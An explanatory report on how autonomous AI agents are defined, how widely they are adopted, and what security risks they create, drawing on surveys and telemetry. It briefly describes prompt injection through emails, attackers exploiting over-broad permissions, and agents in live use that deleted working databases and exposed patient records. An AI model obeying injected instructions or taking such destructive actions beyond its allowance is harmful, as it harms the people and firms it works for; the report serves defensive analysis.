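# Autonomous AI Agents and Machines: How Fast They Are Being Adopted and What Security Risks They Create

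## What is an autonomous system, and how is its independence described?

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a human instructing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, some drones and missiles, and programs that trade shares on their own. The newest kind is the AI agent, in which an AI model uses tools to pursue a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tool here is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox search, a file edit or a bank transfer.

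### How an agent works

A joinery firm with eight staff might connect an agent to its email, accounts software and bank. The owner tells it to pay the invoices due this week and chase customers who are late paying. The language model produces only text and cannot open a mailbox itself, so a surrounding program gives it the goal and a list of available tools, then checks its output for tool requests. The model drafts a short plan and requests a search for the word "invoice". The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model picks out a £1,840 bill from a timber supplier, requests the matching purchase order, compares the two and requests a payment. The bank's reply, an acceptance or an error, comes back as text, and the model plans its next step. This cycle of reading, planning, calling a tool and observing the result repeats until the model reports that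 the task is finished, reaches a limit or sends the owner a question.

The owner gave one instruction, but the agent may have taken forty actions she never specified. Much of the text that shaped those actions came from suppliers, customers and anyone else who has the firm's address.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list the same components for agentic AI: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They distinguish it from generative AI, which makes text or images for a person to use. Agents work towards loosely specified objectives, and some can create other agents to do part of the job.

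### Ability, action space, autonomy and goals

People who call an agent "powerful" or "autonomous" may mean any of four properties. One is capability, which is what the agent can do well if given the chance. The joinery firm's assistant may be excellent at matching bills to orders, and a newer model might be better.

Separately, a system's action space is the full set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach the files in a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser along with the login details, or code execution along with an access token. Because there are several ways to reach the same files, it is easy to underestimate an action space. If the joinery owner withholds the payment tool but leaves the agent a browser signed in to the bank, payments are still in its action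 space.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval, and it depends heavily on configuration. Stein contrasts Siri and Alexa, which seek the user's input at most steps, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which can work through many steps from a single prompt and has a mode that skips permission requests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from the tools it has. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but can affect almost nothing, while an agent with many tools may still ask its user for feedback as it works.

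Some weapons can also do more on their own than they are permitted to do. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage a target.

The remaining property is goal complexity, or how far an agent can break a high-level objective into steps and adapt them over time. Keeping a company solvent through the winter is a more complex goal than paying a single invoice. Stein links this property to the underlying model, how much text it can take in at once, and its memory, but not to its tools.

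The four are not fully independent. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and an owner has little reason to let an incompetent assistant use the bank account unsupervised. But one can change without the others often enough to matter for security. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and the tools that developers attach to it. The joinery firm could make its assistant far more dangerous by changing one setting, even if it kept the same model.

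### Three ways of grading independence

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to a ten-level scheme that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Three later approaches dominate current discussion, one each for cars, weapons and AI agents.

Manufacturers and regulators describe a car's automation using the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). A Level 0 car has no automation. A Level 1 car has a single assistance feature, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and a Level 2 car combines several while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level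 4, it needs no driver under those conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no driver anywhere. The level depends on which feature is on, so it can change during a trip.

SAE's levels describe the role each party should play by design. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, even if she performs it badly. An investigator can therefore use the level to determine who should have been watching the road, but not whether anyone was.

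The scheme also works because a car has one task and a fixed set of controls, which office software lacks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the car levels to AI agents by keeping the six steps for autonomy and adding three dimensions: goal complexity, generality (the range of tasks an agent can handle) and efficacy (its power to change its surroundings). They compare a financial adviser program that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Both might need equally little supervision, so an autonomy level alone would not distinguish them.

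Military writers describe a weapon's autonomy by the human's place in relation to "the loop", meaning the decision process. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the operator can monitor an engagement and halt it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once activated. The category depends on the human's role, so even a technically sophisticated "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop if a person chose its target. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its categories don't cover military hacking agents. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the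 directive within 90 days, so these definitions may change.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should drop the concept of the loop altogether. DiNapoli's first objection is that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is holding a speed and a distance. Similarly, if the joinery owner approves every payment, she is in the loop for payments, but the agent has already decided, without her, which bills to show her.

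DiNapoli also objects that the loop sets no minimum for the quality of human involvement and leaves out people's earlier decisions about how to build and deploy a system. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* had already taken quality into account when it classed weapons under very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

Recent US statements support DiNapoli's point about ambiguity. Targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes a future move from human-in-the-loop systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but that wording does not specify which decisions are critical. DiNapoli's preferred standard, "meaningful human control", may not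 help much, since Just Security considers it equally ambiguous.

**AI agents.** Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role left to its user. They take one research assistant, with the same model, tools and request throughout, and show how it would behave at each of five levels. The exercise supports their main claim, that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is. Applied to the joinery firm, the levels look roughly like this:

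| Level | User's role | What happens at the joinery firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner does the bookkeeping and asks the assistant to summarise a bill or fill in a form |
| 2 | Collaborator | Owner and assistant share out the invoices, and she can take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, asking which suppliers matter most; she comments but does not take over |
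| 4 | Approver | The assistant stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a large payment |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant works alone; the owner can read the log and use an emergency off switch |

This is the most useful of the three for office software, and the TrustX framework already uses it to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, but it has considerable gaps. It deliberately leaves out the action space, so an assistant that can spend £50 and one that can spend £50,000 may be at the same level. A single label is also a poor fit for mixed arrangements. The joinery firm, for example, might let the agent read mail unsupervised but require approval for payments. Feng and colleagues also define "user" to include other AI systems, so an agent with an approver does not necessarily have a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an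 action or can stop it.

Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that bored users may approve whatever appears on the screen, and that an agent told to ask before consequential actions has to recognise which actions are consequential. They add that a Level 4 agent carries similar risks to a Level 5 agent if it needs only one simple approval to do what the Level 5 agent does unaided.

How to measure autonomy is also unsettled. One proposed test runs an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds user involvement until it passes. This seems to measure how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to a developer's design choice.

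### Why action changes the security problem

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), chatbots often do harm through people who act on their output, whereas agents can do it directly. If a chatbot gives the joinery owner the wrong account number for her timber supplier, no money moves until she uses it, and she may notice the mistake or ignore the answer. An agent could pay the wrong account before anyone reads the log.

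Stein cites agents in live use that deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. These mistakes were damaging because the agents had access to tools for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or settling a payment. An agent with only reasoning tools could not have deleted anything, though its errors could still have misled its user.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as much as on the action itself. Deleting a file is a minor problem if the firm backed it up last night, but a serious one if the firm has never made a backup. Even reading data carries some of this risk, because a firm cannot take back confidential information once it has leaked. The timing of human control therefore matters. The five countries' agencies recommend live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval of certain decisions, and auditing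 and reversal afterwards. Only checks made before a payment settles can prevent the loss.

Each connection that makes an agent useful also adds to its attack surface, the term security engineers use for all the points where an attacker could influence or enter a system. At the joinery firm, these include the inbox, every attachment, the accounts software, the agent's stored notes, its bank login and any tool supplied by an outside company. The inbox is the most exposed because anyone can write to it, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email for the model to obey (prompt injection). Stein observes that the action space affects this risk in two ways. An agent that roams the open web is more likely to encounter hostile instructions, and it can carry them out only if it has the tools to act. An agent that reads messages from strangers and can also spend money is therefore especially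 worrying.

The traditional remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access needed for its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe two breaches of this rule: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The joinery firm could follow the rule by letting its agent read one folder of invoices and pay only existing suppliers, up to a fixed sum.

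The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. Much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to spell out the steps, but an owner who cannot foresee the steps will struggle to list the permissions the agent needs, which makes it tempting to grant everything. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then gains all of that access. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, which is hard to reconcile with letting an agent pay a firm's bills.

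### What counts as an agent

There is no standard definition of an AI agent, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the inconsistent use of the word back to the 1970s. Leading companies also define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that files invoices overnight could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because no model chooses the steps. The widest definition in common use, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat.

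These differences in definition affect how many agents are counted. For their index of agents on the market at the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues required a system to make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. They also set criteria for public interest or company size, and for general availability, and excluded tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Of 95 candidates, they kept 30. A public directory, AIAgentsList.com, has more than 600 entries. Both figures are valid, but they follow different entry rules, so comparing them does not show growth.

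Surveys are harder to interpret, because respondents often decide for themselves what counts as an agent. Stein notes that surveys often don't distinguish between using language models and using agents. A company whose staff ask a chatbot to draft payment reminders may give the same answer as the joinery firm, whose software sends the reminders and pays the bills.

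## How many organisations use autonomous agents, and in which sectors?

Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations using AI agents. Statistics offices mostly ask about AI as a whole, and most surveys that ask about agents are of executives, often at large companies. Estimates range from about 1% of firms to more than half, and suggest that agents are fairly common in big companies and still rare in small ones.

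### Official statistics on AI in general

The US Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses for a survey every two weeks. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses with employees used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The figure was 20.6% in mid-June and 17.3% in November 2025.

The Bureau has changed its question twice in that time, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". A joinery firm that used an agent only to pay its bills could truthfully have answered no, because paying bills is not part of production. The Bureau then asked about AI use in "any of its business functions". Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes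 rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026, probably mostly because of the new wording.

The second change followed an executive order, and since October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", noting that this used to be called AI. The new name seems to have made little difference so far, as the overall rate was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after. The new question gives "virtual SI agents for customer service" as an example of use, but the survey still counts agents together with all other AI.

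Counting every firm equally also understates how many people work where AI is in use, because large firms use it more. In Willison's averages to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses more detailed questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded. About 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Only around one in ten of the businesses contacted replied, so the results could be skewed if AI users were more or less willing to answer than others.

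European statistics offices usually report on firms with at least ten employees, which raises their figures relative to the American ones. In Germany, 37% of such firms used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, 55% of enterprises used AI in 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Latvia's rate was only 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). The European Union average was 20% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

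The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of British firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Among smaller firms, the figure was 28%.

These surveys contain little information about agents. ONS divides AI into language models, visual content creation, two kinds of machine learning, robotics and "other", with no category for agents. The most common technologies in Destatis' results are programs that generate images, video or sound, programs that analyse text, and programs that recognise speech.

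### An official question about agents

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 private firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Of the 16% that used AI, 7% used "agentic AI" (the survey's term), including pilots. That is about 1% of all firms.

Even this figure is uncertain, because it rests on only 59 firms, and 16% of them were only running a pilot. Another 13% said they had used agentic AI for more than two years, which would mean since before spring 2023, when few such products were on sale. Some respondents may therefore have counted older automation. In follow-up interviews with 100 businesses, DSIT found that few people knew the term and very few could explain how the technology worked. The survey could also have undercounted use, because the interviewers spoke to whoever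 was responsible for technology. DSIT accepts that this misses tools that staff use without telling anyone.

The 1% figure is also old. The second wave of the survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covered 3,503 firms between January and April 2026. The share of firms using AI had doubled to 32%, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). If 7% of AI users still had agents, about 2% of British firms would have had one by early 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because agents have improved a great deal since the first survey. A single-digit percentage seems plausible across firms of all sizes, but that is an extrapolation.

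### Surveys of executives

Commercial surveys report much more use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Enterprise DNA, a website that collects business statistics on AI, quotes figures from the research company Gartner and the accountancy firm KPMG. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* covers a survey by the IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). The table compares these figures with those from the first British government survey.

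| Survey | Who answered, and when | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, in DSIT | 3,500 UK firms with 5 or more staff, February to May 2025 | Using or piloting agentic AI | 7% of AI users, or about 1% of all firms |
| Gartner, in Enterprise DNA | Organisations, figure current in May 2026 | Has deployed AI agents | 17% |
| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | "Scaling" AI agents | 40% of large organisations, 22% of smaller ones |
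| KPMG, in Enterprise DNA | 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries, second quarter of 2026 | Employees have adopted AI agents | 56% |
| TCS, in Sostav | More than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, 2026 | Agents decide without human approval in several business functions | 10% |

McKinsey's figures are the most informative because they separate organisations by size. The share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. This growth therefore came from the larger companies, which are also the most likely to have security staff.

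KPMG's 56% deserves more caution, because the equivalent figure was 23% one quarter earlier and companies seldom change their practices that fast. A different mix of respondents or a looser understanding of "agent" could explain some of the rise. The survey question also measures adoption by employees, so a company might count as an adopter because a few of its staff had tried an agent. Over the same quarter, the share of organisations coordinating several agents across their work rose from 9% to 18%, still less than a third of the 56%.

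The KPMG and TCS results may both be right, although they look contradictory. An organisation can have many agents and still require a person to approve everything they do. Such an organisation would count towards KPMG's 56% but not TCS's 10%.

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the gap comes from who was surveyed. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Such companies are a tiny fraction of all businesses. McKinsey weights responses by each country's share of the world economy, which corrects for geography but not for company size. Its results are therefore a reasonable guide to large companies but not to typical employers.

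Estimates of AI adoption also depend on who answers for the firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) used surveys of senior executives and, according to ONS, found that 78% of US firms and 71% of UK firms used at least one AI technology, roughly two to three times the official rates. ONS explains that executives tend to report whether anyone in the company uses AI for anything, while lower estimates capture direct use by workers or particular departments. Executive surveys also tend to include bigger firms.

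Employees report more AI use than their employers do. ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education in mid-2026, compared with 35% of firms. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* also reports that 55% of American workers use AI on the job, based on Census Bureau data. Some people evidently use tools that their employer does not know about or does not consider the firm's own. A firm would not report an agent that an employee had connected to a work mailbox from a personal account, and its security checks would probably not cover it either.

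Other researchers measure adoption through payments rather than surveys. Ramp, a company that provides payment cards to businesses, counts a firm as an AI adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. By that test, 55.9% of the American businesses in its data had adopted AI in September 2026, according to Benaich, who says the index covers more than 85,000 businesses. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that the Bureau's old question about goods and services produced figures that were far too low. The jump after the rewording supports that argument, but even with the broader question, the Bureau's rate is less than half of Ramp's. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and its payment data misses free tools and doesn't show whether anyone used the products a firm bought.

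British figures for small firms in 2026 show how far these choices can move a result, even when the subject is AI in general:

- Capital on Tap, a credit card provider, estimated that 12.8% of small and midsize firms were paying for AI tools, according to TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic*.
- The government's telephone survey found 32% of firms using AI, though it included large firms too.
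- Half of small and midsize firms used AI in British Chambers of Commerce's *Major jump in tech adoption*, an online survey of 668 businesses in January and February.
- Intuit, which sells the accounting software QuickBooks, found that 88% of small businesses used AI regularly, according to TechRadar's *UK SMBs are now using more AI than their American counterparts*.

The lowest and highest figures both come from companies that sell to small businesses, so commercial interest cannot fully explain the differences, though it still deserves some weight. McKinsey, KPMG and TCS all sell advice or services connected with AI, and they benefit when executives believe that their competitors are moving ahead. A sponsor can influence the results without inventing anything, because it chooses the question, the respondents and the number in the headline. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026)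 is more cautious. It describes its sample of over 2,000 small and midsize firms in 12 countries as non-representative, and notes only that some are experimenting with agents.

### Sector by sector

Software development has the clearest evidence of agent use. Tinkoff and colleagues report that about two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, rising to 31% at larger enterprises. These figures cover every industry, so they include banks whose programmers use coding agents. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such tools. This suggests some of these agents are doing work that companies would otherwise have paid for.

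For other sectors, the DSIT survey gives a rough picture of early 2025. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 5% were using agentic AI. The rate was 10% in information and communication, and 12% in a combined group of farming, mining, manufacturing and energy firms. The 12% figure is odd because Bonney and colleagues found American manufacturers lagging behind in AI use generally. Manufacturers may have counted robots or control systems they already had, or the result may be due to chance, since only 59 firms across all sectors were using agents. The survey is therefore not good evidence that factories lead offices in adopting agents.

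Customer service is one of the most obvious uses for agents, and the best figure on their use there is for spending. Salesforce, a business software company, sells agents under the name Agentforce. Its revenue from them reached an annual rate of $1.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, up 205% in a year, according to Enterprise DNA. Sales are growing rapidly, but the figure doesn't show how many organisations are buying the agents or how much the agents do without staff. Surveys of customer service more often cover AI in general. In Intuit's research, for example, 39% named customer service as a use of AI.

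Finance has high rates of AI use, but these rates don't measure the use of agents either. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large American firms in finance, information and professional services used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Firms outside the finance industry also do financial work, and Destatis found that 28% of German firms using AI applied it to bookkeeping, financial control or financial administration.

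According to Kent Applied's compilation, 25.3% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, almost the same as the rate for all businesses. The category includes child care, and rates varied widely within it. Nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. These figures also cover AI in general, not autonomous agents specifically.

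Business surveys do not cover government. DSIT excluded public administration, defence, education and health from its sample, and the Census Bureau's survey covers only businesses. A count of agents in government would have to come from departments' own inventories of their AI systems. To be useful for security, an inventory would need to record which systems can take actions and what they have permission to change.

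### Wide use, little hands-off automation

In most organisations that use AI, people still do the work with its help. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, which found that half of workers at small American businesses use AI at work. Among those users, 64% said they mainly used it for personal productivity, such as drafting, summarising and brainstorming, and 26% used it to help with recurring tasks. Only 6% of users, or about 3% of all small-business workers, said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

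Surveys of firms show a similar pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of AI-using firms said in the Census Bureau's supplementary questions that they used AI only to assist with tasks, not to replace or create any. ONS found that only 10% of British AI-using firms with at least ten employees used it extensively, though it treats results from this new question as an early indication. In a 2025 DSIT survey, 67% of AI-using firms reported that people did significant checking of AI output or decisions, and only 2% reported no checking. Firms may check less now, and managers' reports of checking are weaker evidence than records of what staff did.

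Large companies are also cautious. According to Sostav, TCS found that 10% let agents make decisions without approval across several functions, and only 9% used agents that could safely coordinate work between different company applications. The executives surveyed ranked security and risk management above cost and speed when choosing AI products.

Figures for workers and firms are not interchangeable, however, and the Chamber Foundation's 6% could understate how many businesses have handed work over to agents. The owner of the joinery firm set up the agent and would say that she automates a workflow, but her seven employees might use AI only to write emails, or not at all. At most one of the firm's eight workers would report hands-off automation, even though the agent pays all the firm's bills.

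## What do agents do, and how often without human approval?

Surveys can show how many firms have an agent, but not what those agents do. To learn that, researchers use public lists of the tools that agents can call, and telemetry, the usage data that a product records automatically. Both sources suggest that agents mainly do software work. The newest telemetry also suggests that many people no longer check each step and review only the plan or the finished result. Nobody has measured the share of all agent actions that happen without human approval, and most of the large datasets belong to companies that sell agents.

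### The tools agents can call

Many agents reach the outside world through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, introduced in November 2024. To let agents read a calendar or issue a refund, for example, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server that offers one or more tools. Many developers publish their servers, so outsiders can see what agents could be doing. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created up to February 2026.

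Stein used a language model to sort the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The joinery firm's agent uses a perception tool to search the inbox and an action tool to pay the timber supplier. Human checkers agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are harder to secure because an agent whose payment tool is blocked may still be able to make payments another way, as with the joinery firm's signed-in browser.

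Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers for such work received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of the tools, but their servers received 5% of downloads. Stein also rated the stakes of each tool, using a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of that scale, such as systems administration. In higher-stakes occupations, the tools tend to handle lower-stakes tasks. For example, medical tools might process images but not authorise prescriptions.

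Finance is the exception, with far more action tools than its stakes would predict. The number of public servers that can make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers seem to have kept pace with the rest. The count doesn't measure how many payments agents made or how much money moved, but it does show that many developers expect agents to pay for things. Stein found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is harder to reverse. Stein has been sharing the monitoring work with the Bank of England because of the possible risks to the financial system.

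Download counts are a poor measure of how much agents use a tool. Stein could find them for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and each download records an installation, not a call. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may add to the count each time even if the agent never uses the tool, while a firm that installed it once and uses it all day counts once. The figures also leave out private copies, tools that run on someone else's servers, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, which a joinery firm would probably use. Stein credits each download to every tool on the server, so a browser server with twenty tools counts for more than a payment server with one tool and the same number of downloads.

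Stein accepts that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers want agents that can act, but weak evidence of how much agents act in practice. The dominance of software work looks more solid, because on Smithery, a directory that counts some actual uses, IT tools made up 80% of those uses, not far below their share of downloads.

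### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives better evidence of human approval than a list of tools, which cannot show whether anyone approved their use. It draws on two sets of the company's own records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers whole sessions in Claude Code. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents. The API data is more varied, but Anthropic cannot link the calls into sessions.

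Claude Code mostly worked in short bursts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. This growth was mostly in a tiny share of turns, and almost every percentile below the 99th barely changed. Duration is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model doing the same work would appear less autonomous.

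At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

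This is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up. And if users interrupt 9% of turns, the other 91% run until the agent stops by itself. Telemetry cannot easily show whether the user was watching closely during those turns or was away.

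### What "a human in the loop" meant in the API data

In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible, though both figures may be less reassuring than they sound.

Claude classified each call by reading its context. When Anthropic checked the results, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also miss some involvement, because a customer might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Involvement "in some way" is also a much looser test than approval. A person who gives an instruction and reads the answer ten minutes later is involved, but did not approve the steps in between.

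Humans were also less involved in more complex tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

The 0.8% figure is a share of individual actions, so it can understate the risk of a whole task. If the joinery firm's agent takes forty actions to pay one bill, the payment is only 2.5% of them but carries most of the danger. Coding agents lower the figure further because they repeatedly read and edit files, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. Even at 0.8%, the sample contained about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions.

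Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. The riskiest group it lists, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests. It cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in its data, which scored 7.7 for autonomy, ever took place. Few actions in early 2026 were both high-risk and highly autonomous, and some of those may have been simulations. But the analysis excludes uses confined to a handful of customers, to protect their privacy.

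### Who makes the decisions

People can direct an agent's work without approving its individual actions, by setting the goal and choosing the approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how many decisions people make, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

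Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. The "how" can matter more for security. A person may make a sensible planning decision to clear out old test data, but the agent makes the execution decisions about which folder and delete command to use, and a wrong choice could destroy a database.

Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. People who showed expert knowledge of the task got about 12 actions per prompt and novices about five, so the users best able to spot mistakes also delegated the longest runs of work. One weakness of the measure is that it counts trivial and momentous decisions equally. It also leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent with no one at the keyboard. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. People presumably decide less during those runs, so the figures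 probably overstate human control across all uses of Claude Code.

### Approving results instead of steps

Newer figures that Anthropic released in August suggest that approving individual steps is a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, while the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve most of them too. But users do seem to consider plans more carefully than individual commands.

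Many users no longer see permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly any code.

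On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated check rather than a person reviews each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. The user hears about a block only if the agent gets stuck or needs a go-ahead. In late October, the company began extending auto mode to most of its other apps on those plans. Large corporate customers initially had to opt in. The February figures on approval therefore describe a product that asked the user by default, which the current one mostly doesn't do.

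Two datasets from outside Anthropic show a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests written by GitHub's Copilot agent. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which takes effect only when someone merges it. In 58% of cases, no human intervened while the agent worked. When developers did intervene, they gave a median of two rounds of feedback, often small requests. The work done without intervention did not necessarily go unreviewed, because someone still had to decide whether to merge it. The sample also includes pull requests that nobody merged, so some of the 58% may be work that the developer ignored.

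SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026) collects about 18,000 coding-agent sessions from 707 public projects, with data through 4 September 2026. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project rose from 18.3% in February to 52.6% in early September. *SWE-chat* added many new sessions during that time, so part of the rise may reflect a change in contributors.

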